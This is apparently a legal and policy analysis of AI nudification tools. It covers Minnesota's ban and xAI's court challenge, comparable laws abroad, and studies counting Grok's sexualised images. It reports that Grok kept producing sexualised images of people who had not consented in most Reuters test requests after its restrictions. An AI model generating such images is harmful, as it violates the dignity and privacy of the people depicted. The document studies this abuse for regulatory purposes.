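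A missing watermark therefore doesn't show whether a picture is AI-generated, because the picture may be a real photograph, it may come from a model that adds no mark, or someone may have removed the mark. Software that looks for other signs of AI is less certain than a watermark. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, tested such software on an image it knew to be AI-generated, and the results were inconclusive until forensic experts also examined the image.

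### Offenders the victim knows, and strangers

A girl whose classmate made the picture can often sue him by name from the start, without a subpoena or an unmasking test, because someone in the group chat usually knows who sent it first. In the South Korean campaign, where most suspects knew their victims, police took action in 80% of deepfake cases. In the Pennsylvania case, the plaintiffs attribute the pictures of at least 59 girls to students at the same school, although they can't identify the tools used.

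A victim may know who is responsible and still be unable to prove it. At Westfield High School in New Jersey, boys made deepfakes of Francesca Mani and several other girls, and New Jersey 101.5 reports that none of the boys was charged. The girl who later sued ClothOff also had a classmate to sue, but the Fifth Amendment was an obstacle. Former partners can also hide behind false accounts, as Strahler did in Ohio, but a victim who can name a few likely suspects is in a much better position than one who can't. The original photograph can shorten the list. If she showed it to only forty followers, the creator is probably one of them or got it from one of them, but if she posted it publicly, it helps very little.

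Strangers mostly use public photographs. Three Arizona women sued several men and companies in state court in January 2026, alleging that people used their Instagram posts to make pornographic videos (Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026)). The 650,000 users of MrDeepFakes and the 1,200 people on the New York sites give an idea of the scale. Police also struggle when they start without a name. In an Ottawa investigation involving dozens of women, officers had no suspect for nearly four months. An Airbnb reservation then led them to a man in Nova Scotia, who now faces 79 charges (CBC News' *How Ottawa police tracked down suspects in AI deepfake investigation* (2026)).

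These counts come from individual cases and don't show what share of all victims know the offender. That share matters a great deal to the argument for liability. Suppose that a victim who knows the offender has a 50% chance of winning against him and a victim of a stranger has a 5% chance. If 70% of victims know the offender, the average chance is 36.5%. If only 30% do, it falls to 18.5%. Either way, a creator who knows his victim faces a 50% risk, and a stranger who understands the odds has little to fear. Hermes, writing about Michigan's law against making intimate deepfakes, points out that detection is likely to be rare when the creator never shares the picture. The victim may then not know there is anyone to look for.

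## Laws that regulate the software, and the challenges to them

A rule on the software works even if nobody finds the picture or learns who made it. In February 2026 three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of them had learned in June 2024 that he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account. An unmasking order would not have helped them, because they already knew his name. The committee was considering HF 1606, a bill to stop companies from offering the tools.

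### What Minnesota forbids

Governor Tim Walz signed Minnesota's ban on nudification technology on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. In the legislature, 197 members had voted for it and one against. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes it as the first outright ban in any state.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who "owns or controls" a website, application, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to nudify a picture or video, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable viewer would believe the part is that person's. The ban doesn't apply if the tool requires substantial technological or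 artistic skill from the user, so a photo editor for painting by hand remains legal. The law also prohibits advertising or promoting a banned service.

The operator is liable even if it did not know what the user was doing and the user never shared the result. Consent is not a defence. If a schoolboy uses a company's tool to make a fake nude and then deletes it, only the company has broken this law.

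The person in the picture can sue the operator for up to three times her actual losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and her lawyer's fees. She does not have to prove that software is a product or that she was physically injured, two obstacles to an ordinary design-defect claim. Recoverable fees may also persuade a lawyer to take a case with a small award. But the law does not help her find or serve an operator like ClothOff's.

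Minnesota's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. xAI's lawyers calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over nation's first AI 'nudification' law* (2026). That total assumes the maximum penalty for each image. An earlier draft made $500,000 the minimum, according to a summary by the Minnesota House Research Department, so $50 billion would have been the least a court could impose. Under the enacted version, a judge could choose $1,000 an image, for a total of $100 million. The Constitution also forbids grossly excessive fines. Still, a company can't know in advance what penalty a judge would choose, which gives it a reason to block more than the law requires.

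### The case so far

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July and two days later asked for an emergency order. Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused it on 31 July. Donovan Frank, the federal judge in charge of the case, thought that a company in real danger would not have waited nearly three months after the signing.

On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement while the case continued. He gave the same reason and added that xAI had not shown it would suffer harm that money could not repair. He found that the public interest favoured the state, since xAI did not dispute that the images do harm. Frank did not decide whether the law is constitutional, although the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) presents the ruling as a victory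 for the law. He called the free speech issues "complex" and left them for later, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports.

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit paused enforcement during the appeal in a single sentence that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The court may have accepted xAI's argument that it had not delayed. In February it had refused to suspend Minnesota's election deepfake law for Mary Franson, who waited 16 months (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)), and xAI had waited less than three. It may also think that xAI will probably win on free speech. No later ruling appears to have settled the point by early December 2026.

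The pause may protect only xAI, and only from enforcement by the state. xAI had asked Frank to stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI, and since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in Trump v. CASA, federal judges generally cannot protect companies that are not parties to a case. If the Eighth Circuit's order has the same limit, Ellison could still pursue an ordinary nudification site. An order against an attorney general does not normally bind private citizens, so victims may still be able to sue xAI under the law, though the company would raise the same constitutional objections.

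### Whether a tool's output is speech

The level of scrutiny a court applies may decide the case. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must then show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means that would work. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech only incidentally. Such a law must serve a substantial interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary.

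The state maintains that the ban regulates conduct. In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers point out that xAI, in its complaint, calls its image generator, Grok Imagine, a tool and describes the output as images "that users create". They compare the ban with a federal law against devices that break digital locks on copyrighted works. An appeals court upheld that law, reasoning that selling such devices is no more expressive than selling lock picks to people who break into bookshops. The state's lawyers add that xAI can't rely on its users' free speech rights, because it bans, and has sued, the users who make these images.

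The comparison has a weakness. A judge can tell that a burglar used a lock pick without examining anyone's speech, but has to look at what Grok drew to know whether xAI broke the law. In Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law whose text distinguishes speech by what it expresses is content-based, even if the government's motive is innocent. A state could hardly escape the First Amendment by licensing printing presses according to what they print. The state's lawyers also weakened their own position in a footnote. Responding to xAI's argument that Minnesota should punish only the spread of these images, they wrote that Grok disseminates each image to the user who asked for it. If that is true, xAI is harder to describe as only a toolmaker.

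Minnesota has a good fallback argument in State v. Casillas (2020), in which its Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a law against sharing real intimate images. But that law requires the sharer to have known, or had reason to know, that the person did not consent, and it has exceptions for matters such as news and medicine. HF 1606 has no such requirement or exceptions. On MPR News (2026), law professor Jeff Kosseff still thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California had with its election deepfake law, because California was restricting political speech.

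### Shirtless men and sumo wrestlers

xAI's main complaint is overbreadth, meaning that the law covers too much lawful speech along with the harmful images. The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual assault statute, where the term includes the inner thigh and the breast. Fortune (2026) reports xAI's objection that people routinely show these parts of the body in public. One of the company's examples is a generated picture of Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois and Chris Christie, a former governor of New Jersey, as sumo wrestlers, according to TechSpot.

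The state's lawyers answer that parody is exempt because no reasonable person would believe it. That is not quite the law's test, since a viewer can know that the two governors never took up sumo and still believe the bare chest is Pritzker's. The lawyers also say that satirists can make the same picture in Photoshop, but that helps only people who can use Photoshop.

The broad definition does cover pictures that a law limited to complete nudity would miss. Many of the pictures in the Grok scandal showed women in bikinis, and in January 2026 eight senators asked AI companies about "bikini" and "non-nude" images made without consent (National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026)). The state contrasts a competitive swimmer who poses in trunks with a fully dressed person whom software depicts in trunks. This explains the harm persuasively, but the two cases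 differ in consent, which the law does not mention.

xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court that Minnesota "would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves", according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. The state replies that a consenting adult can take a nude photograph instead. That would not help a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast surgery, or an actor who has agreed to a generated scene. An exception for consent would cover both, but it would bring back the problem that a filter cannot tell who consented.

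The number of such cases matters because xAI has challenged the whole law before anyone has enforced it. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Moody v. NetChoice, a company that challenges a whole law on free speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. Minnesota can cite child sexual abuse material and images of unwilling adults as legitimate applications, and its lawyers complain that xAI has offered no figures for the lawful images the ban would block. Without them, xAI may have to wait to bring its challenge until the state penalises it for a particular picture.

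### Whether punishing users would be enough

Under strict scrutiny, xAI can defeat the law by pointing to a less restrictive measure that would work as well. It has cited penalties for users, including those in Minnesota's deepfake statute and the Take It Down Act. A federal court may therefore have to decide whether liability for creators and distributors can replace rules on the software.

Minnesota argues that punishing users is not enough, because someone must first see the picture and report it, the police must identify the user, and the user must be within reach of a Minnesota court. The state also argues that the victim's dignity suffers as soon as the tool makes the picture, so any penalty for sharing it comes too late. Its lawyers quote the Supreme Court's remark in Grokster that a suit against the distributor of a copying device may be "the only practical alternative" when too many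 people misuse it. They also note that xAI's abuse reports outnumbered the 244 arrests that followed, although those reports may not concern images made with Grok.

The legislature's witnesses complicate the argument, because they knew the man responsible for the pictures. A law against creating intimate deepfakes, such as England's, could have punished him without restricting anybody's software, but it would not have prevented the pictures. An alternative must be at least as effective as the restriction it would replace. Penalties for users probably fail that test, because courts can identify few of the strangers who make such pictures.

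xAI's more promising alternative is a narrower rule on tools. Dunn told the judge that Minnesota could concentrate on consent and distribution, and could add a safe harbour for platforms that act in good faith. This would still regulate the software. If the courts strike down HF 1606 because it lacks such limits, the state could pass a version that includes them, and the case would have said little about whether suing users is enough.

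### What changed in Grok

According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), xAI told the court it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, added restrictions specific to the state, and recorded an increase of more than 10% in its moderation of image-editing prompts from users there. These changes counted against xAI, because a company that has already complied is at less risk of penalties while it waits for a ruling.

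xAI's selective shutoff is also good evidence that an operator can apply such a rule to a hosted model. The state had argued that xAI could switch the feature off selectively, and within weeks xAI did so for one state. In January, X had similarly said it would block such edits in places where they are illegal.

There is less evidence about the law's results. Grok now blocks over 10% more image-editing prompts from Minnesota than it did before the law, but nobody outside xAI knows how many of the extra prompts came from abusers and how many from people making jokes about governors. The figures also don't show whether the blocked users went elsewhere. The restriction applies only to users in Minnesota, so it doesn't protect a woman who lives in Minneapolis from a man in Wisconsin. The law still lets her sue, and if courts accept that a state can regulate what happens outside its borders in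 this way, xAI would have to extend the filter to everyone.

### The federal government's objections

The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, the day before the injunction hearing. Such a statement gives the government's views without making it a party. The department did not ask Frank to block the law, and it said it shared Minnesota's aim. But it said HF 1606 lacks three limits found in federal law, which requires a person to act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern and, for adults, applies only without consent. It gave the example of a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

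The point about consent is fair, but the rest of the comparison is less useful because the Take It Down Act punishes people who publish images and does not cover the tools that make them. A state law is not unconstitutional merely because it goes further than a federal one, unless Congress has overridden the state law.

The department also relied on President Trump's executive orders against what it called "50 discordant" state rules. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* quotes the department's warning that excessive state measures could damage the country's economy and security. A December 2025 order told the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, and the same order said the administration's proposed legislation should leave state child safety protections alone,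 which would arguably spare much of HF 1606.

The department went further in Colorado, where in April 2026 it joined xAI's suit against the state's law on discrimination by AI systems, as the Miami Herald reported. Within days, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement while legislators considered replacing the law (Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026)). The department may have been more cautious in its Minnesota filing because defending nudification tools in public is unattractive.

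Congress has so far been reluctant to override state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. No general override appears to have become law since, although the White House has kept pressing for one.

### Drawing the line by purpose or by safeguards

Other legislatures have tried to avoid Minnesota's problems by limiting which tools their laws cover. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This test covers almost nothing lawful, but it also excludes all general image services, and a nudification site could escape it by adding an unrelated feature, such as a tool for recolouring furniture.

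The NO FAKES Act uses a purpose test that a product can fail in more ways. Under the version that senators introduced in April 2025, a company would be liable for a product that is designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas, that has little other commercial use, or that the company markets for making them. This resembles Grokster, since advertising can make a lawful tool unlawful. But the bill refers to replicas of a "specifically identified individual", so a tool built to undress anyone at all might fall outside it. The bill covers voices and likenesses, not written statements, so it would do nothing for the plumber. It would replace some state laws on replicas but largely spare those on sexually explicit ones. It was still pending in June 2026.

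The British government announced in December 2025 that it would criminalise creating or supplying nudification tools, and used its Crime and Policing Bill to do so. The bill appears to have become law in spring 2026, although ministers usually bring new offences into force later. It also created an offence covering AI models made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. Both offences concern what a tool is designed for, so a general chatbot that undresses people in images because it lacks safeguards is mainly a matter for regulators.

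The European Union's test also covers general tools. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a prohibition to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers systems meant for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that a company supplies without reasonable measures to prevent them from producing such material. The agreement gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply, and breaches of the Act's prohibitions can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban is too new to have an enforcement record.

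The European test imposes a duty on a general service like Grok but lets it defend itself by showing what precautions it took. It also takes account of consent. These features are close to the changes Dunn said Minnesota should make. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, the same difficulty Judge Cason faced with OpenAI, although a regulator can publish guidance in advance and demand test results.

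### Old laws and official investigations

Some authorities have relied on existing statutes. The San Francisco City Attorney sued nudification sites under California's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers seek penalties for any business practice that breaks another law. The city could therefore rely on laws against intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material without asking a court to approve a new restriction on speech. One operator, Briver, agreed in June 2025 to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites. The general penalty under the unfair competition law is up to $2,500 per violation, a small fraction of Minnesota's maximum, but the case has helped close sites whose advertising left little doubt about their purpose. It would be much harder to prove that a general image service runs an unlawful business.

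After the Grok scandal, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general opened one of xAI two days later. X at first limited the edits only for some free users, then blocked them for both free and paying users on 14 January, according to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January to demand further action, and the European Commission began proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. The timing suggests that official pressure on the company achieved within about two weeks what prosecuting users could not have, though bad publicity and nervous advertisers must have contributed.

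The Online Safety Act regulates services on which users share material with each other. Ofcom could therefore examine X as a host platform, but it said that it could not investigate the making of illegal images on the separate Grok service. So a rule written for host platforms may apply to a picture that Grok posts on X but not to the same picture on a user's phone. After Ofcom identified this gap, ministers promised to extend the law to more chatbots.

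Courts can also order companies to change their software. In March 2026 a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop producing undressed images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance. In the United States, liability matters even to a company as large as SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for potential losses from suits over Grok and other claims, according to the Minnesota brief.

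### Why the duty stops at the download

The operator of a hosted model can check the prompt and any uploaded photograph before the model runs, and the result before the user sees it. If an abuser finds a weakness, the operator can correct it for everyone the same day. A court can order such a correction and use the logs to check whether the operator made it.

These rules do not work once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, because the user then decides whether to run any filter with it. A penalty for each use has little effect when nobody can count the uses. The law can therefore regulate the release of an open-weight model, but it cannot control later use through the developer.

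Minnesota's wording leaves unclear whether a developer is liable for a model it has given away. The developer owns its software, and the ban mentions downloads, so a court might fine it for each copy of a model that can nudify a photograph. The exemption for technical skill may not help, because it concerns skill in shaping the picture, and a model that undresses people on a one-line instruction requires none, however hard it was to install. On another reading, a developer that has given its model away no longer "controls" the service and never "allowed" the particular misuse. No court appears to have ruled on this. A small developer that took the harsher reading seriously would have to keep its model off the internet altogether, because it cannot keep copies out of Minnesota once people start sharing them.

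The EU's AI Act exempts much open-source software from its rules, but not from its outright prohibitions, so the developer of an open system must consider the new ban before releasing it. The developer could leave sexual images out of the training data, which gives the model less to draw on, although other people can train it further. Britain's offence for models adapted to produce child sexual abuse material covers possession as well as release, so police who find such a model on a private computer can bring a charge without proving that the owner made any particular image with it. Extending that approach to models that make sexual images of adults would be harder, because a model that can draw nudes has many lawful uses, and possessing one is weak evidence of what its owner intends.

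### App stores, model-sharing sites and payment firms

Most people who misuse open-weight models probably use an app or website that somebody else has built on one, rather than installing a model themselves. They have to find the service and often pay for it, and the companies that help them do so are gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, because they can refuse to cooperate.

App stores review software before they list it, and a store that removes a nudification app blocks most teenagers with phones from getting it. Minnesota's ban applies to an app's owner and does not clearly apply to the store. The separate ban on advertising and promotion could apply to a store that recommends the app or a social network that sells it advertising space. A social network would probably invoke Section 230, which HF 1606 expressly leaves intact.

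Model-sharing sites, where people post open-weight models for others to download, are the closest thing to a point of control over those models. The Next Web mentions reports that the software behind nudification apps often comes from these sites. The sites can't recall copies people have already downloaded, but they can remove versions adapted to undress people or trained to imitate a particular woman. Removal makes these versions harder to find without forbidding open release, and it would burden researchers less than Miotti and Wasil's plan.

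Payment firms can cut off operators who ignore courts. In Perfect 10 v. Visa (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a card company was not liable merely for processing payments to websites that sold stolen pictures. California takes a different approach to intimate deepfakes in a 2025 law, AB 621. A company that provides a service essential to a deepfake pornography business is presumed to be knowingly assisting it if it continues for 30 days after receiving evidence of what the business does. This is much like the old rule for bookshops, which Zeran removed for online services, but it applies to companies further along the supply chain. The law does not require these companies to filter or monitor content, and it can be enforced without finding an operator abroad.

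Intermediaries also make mistakes, and they have little reason to avoid them. A payment firm earns almost nothing from one small customer, so it will usually drop one that attracts complaints. In July 2025 the games marketplace itch.io hid thousands of adult games from its search pages after payment firms raised concerns, without first giving the games' makers a hearing. Many of the games were legal and had nothing to do with real people. A statute like AB 621 at least requires evidence about a particular business, but a nervous bank may drop the business before seeing any.

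## Measurements of the tools and of what platforms remove

Most of the tools run in private, so it is hard to measure whether refusals by operators, app stores or payment firms reduce abuse. Grok was an exception because its account on X posted its pictures publicly, and researchers collected large numbers of them.

### Counting Grok's pictures

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days starting that day, the Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, took these totals from a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a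 selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images posted in those nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X, used a smaller sample and a broader definition. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted from 29 December to 8 January. It counted images as sexualised if they showed anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 images (65%) met this definition, and 101 sexualised images showed children. Scaled up to all the images Grok had posted, these figures became about three million sexualised images and more than 23,000 of children.

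The margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n images is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is less than 0.7 percentage points for the 65% figure. The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on only 101 pictures, and the same formula gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The gap between 1.8 million and three million, which is far too big to be sampling error, exists because the journalists counted only women and set a stricter threshold.

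A third sample covers the start of the craze. Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. Google's Gemini model classified 53% of them as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

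None of these counts measures consent, which is usually the legal question. All three would include a woman who asked Grok to edit her own photograph to show her in a bikini, and an invented character in a swimsuit. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were written under somebody else's post, but that figure includes people asking Grok to check a fact, so it isn't the share of pictures made without consent. The Centre for Information Resilience, another research group, looked at 1,625 requests it had already classed as abusive and found that 72% concerned women (CIR's *Grok’d*). Because that sample contains only abusive requests, it can't show how common the abuse was.

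### Before and after the January restrictions

On 9 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still let people make pictures without a subscription. On 14 January X announced that it would also block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

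Bouchaud's organisation, AI Forensics, kept sampling Grok's images and found in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that the share showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the end of December to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. If Grok had posted as many images as before, the number showing people in minimal attire would have fallen by at least 80%. Conger and colleagues report that Grok also posted significantly fewer images, so the true reduction was larger.

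This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of a software control, and the result is encouraging, but the cause is unclear. Interest in Grok's bikini pictures had surged within days and might have faded just as fast. The paywall also changed who was asking, since verified accounts made 22% of the requests before it and almost all of them afterwards. Most of the fall came before X announced the block on edits, which suggests either that the paywall caused much of it or that xAI had already tightened its filter without telling anyone. Sending Grok an identical set of requests before and after each change could have separated the filter's effect from changes in interest, but nobody appears to have started early enough. xAI's decision to switch the feature off only for users in Minnesota offers another chance, because a comparison with Wisconsin would remove most of these difficulties,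 but only xAI has the figures.

By spring the abuse had become smaller and steadier. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after X had refused them official data access. Grok had posted an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. One of the researchers reviewed all the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured, the share is 2.94%.

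| Source | Dates of images | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | Anyone in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people, which Grok met | 2.9% to 3.1% |

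The table does not show a fall from 65% to 3%, because the last row uses a much stricter test. Only the two rows on minimal attire measure the same thing on different dates. Fontana and colleagues say they have no comparable earlier period and can't tell whether the abuse was rising or falling. Their figure may be a little low, because X or its users may have deleted some of the worst pictures before anyone could classify them. But even if all 1,436 missing conversations had contained an intimate deepfake, the rate would have been only 5.8%.

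The reviewer rejected 42% of the cases the AI model had flagged. AI models also did most of the classifying for the January counts, so those may also contain errors. The error there was probably smaller, because spotting a bikini is easier than judging whether a user asked for an intimate image of a real person.

The spring data are also relevant to suits against users. The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, and nine of those accounts produced a fifth of the cases. X could have removed that fifth by suspending those nine accounts, at least until their owners opened new ones. Because the feature had been limited to paying subscribers since January, X presumably held payment details for most of these users, which would make them much easier to identify than an ordinary anonymous poster.

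Users asked Grok to remove clothing or show more of the body in only 42% of the requests. Most of the others were for changes of outfit, pose or setting that made an ordinary photograph sexual, so a filter that looked only for nudity would have let through a large share of the requests.

### Asking the models directly

Another way to test a safeguard is to send it requests and count the refusals. Nine Reuters reporters did this with Grok's chatbot just after the restrictions, using fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and telling it that the people pictured had not consented. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the story as carried by the Irish Examiner, reports that Grok produced a sexualised image in 45 of 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 attempts on 27 and 28 January. It replied that a request was inappropriate in only seven cases.

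The public account had largely stopped, but the private chatbot was still complying most of the time. Its compliance rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds, but if each attempt were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. xAI did not tell Reuters whether it had changed anything.

The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused all of them. This comparison is more useful to a plaintiff in a design-defect case than any of the counts of images, because it shows that three competitors were already using a safer design. The reporters did not ask for full nudity and made straightforward requests, so the test doesn't measure how well the three models would resist a user determined to get around their refusals. It also doesn't measure the drawback of stricter models, since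 nobody counted how many harmless requests they refuse.

People who could no longer get a picture from Grok on X could open the Grok app, where the result did not appear in public. Victims were better off because far fewer strangers saw the pictures, but the number of pictures made may have fallen much less than the public counts did.

### The supply of models and nudification sites

Refusals by a hosted model do not affect someone who has an open-weight one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how easy it had become to get open-weight models that reproduce a particular person. People make these variants by training an existing model further on photographs of that person, then post them for others to download. On Civitai, a popular model-sharing site, the Oxford researchers found 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded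 them 14.9 million times since November 2022.

The "Celebrity" tag is misleading, because some of the people depicted were hardly famous. One had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also labelled by hand another 15,349 variants from Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they couldn't tell what the variants produced. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy" and well under 1% had an explicit one, but Civitai did not allow sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a good reason to leave such tags off. Download counts are also a poor guide to harm, because one person may download a variant and never use it, while another makes thousands of pictures with it.

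Other figures are more useful for deciding whom to regulate. All the "Celebrity" variants came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. A site that banned its few dozen busiest uploaders could remove a good part of the supply. New uploads jumped in August 2024, when a developer released a more capable open-weight model. The timing fits the campaigners' argument that developers' decisions affect how much abuse is possible, though it doesn't prove that the release caused the jump.

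People also paid to have variants made. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined the "bounties" that Civitai users offered for custom work. Of the 321 bounties requesting a deepfake of a real person, 289 targeted women, 31 targeted men and one targeted a non-binary person. Only 24 were openly sexual, which again may reflect the site's rules as much as the buyers' intentions.

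In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment firms, banned variants that depict real people. Within two months 404 Media found that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where the Oxford researchers had counted fewer than 200 the previous December. The copies equal about one-seventh of the 34,439 on Civitai. This roughly measures how much of the supply reappeared on one other large site, but leaves out smaller sites and private collections. It also counts files rather than users, and a casual user who finds a dead link may give up even though a copy exists elsewhere.

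Nudification sites require no such effort from their users. Fontana and colleagues cite two studies of them, one of 20 websites and one of 29 apps. Many of the websites were aimed specifically at pictures of women, and the apps' marketing and pricing encouraged the abuse, which makes it hard for operators to claim they did not expect it. Indicator estimated in July 2025 that 85 such sites had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month, and that 18 of them had earned between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. The top of that range is seven times the bottom, which shows how little outsiders know about these businesses' sales. Even the lower figure would cover a penalty like the $100,000 that Briver paid in San Francisco.

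The same traffic suggests that many users would not have moved to nudification sites when Grok refused their requests. Those sites were already easy to find in mid-December, yet the number of images on X rose fourteenfold only when a free tool became a craze on a network people already used. Many who asked Grok for such a picture had probably never looked for a nudification site. This is an inference from the timing, since nobody tracked those users afterwards.

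### After MrDeepFakes closed

Researchers have studied displacement more carefully for sites that share deepfakes. MrDeepFakes itself arose from displacement, opening a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. Conger and colleagues, citing an academic study, report that the site held 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. It closed in May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act.

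*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) treats the vote and the closure as one event and examines what followed on three other sites, using weekly counts of posts from November 2024 to September 2025. One site was 4chan, an anonymous message board. The paper does not name the other two, to avoid advertising them.

Their method, called a synthetic control, estimates what would have happened without the event. Each site has sections for deepfakes and sections for ordinary pornography. The researchers combined the ordinary sections into a weighted average, choosing the weights so that the average followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. If Y(t) is the number of deepfake posts in week t, and X₁(t), X₂(t) and so on are the numbers in the ordinary sections, the estimated effect is

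Y(t) − [w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + …],

where the weights w are never negative and add up to one. To see whether a gap could be chance, they repeated the calculation as if each ordinary section had been the one affected, and checked where the real gap ranked.

The deepfake section of the first unnamed site gained 737 more posts a week than its synthetic twin, and 111 more newly active contributors. The second site's section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, while its sections for "fakes" and celebrities showed no significant change. 4chan's adult request board gained 3,294 posts a week. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from threads there, and 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

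The first site's results are statistically sound, since its deepfake section ranked first of 27, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The 4chan result is much weaker. It compares only ten sections, so a section would rank first by chance one time in ten, and 4chan had returned from an outage of a week and a half only days before the House vote. But the rise on the first site began in mid-March, six weeks before that vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which had a deadline that month.

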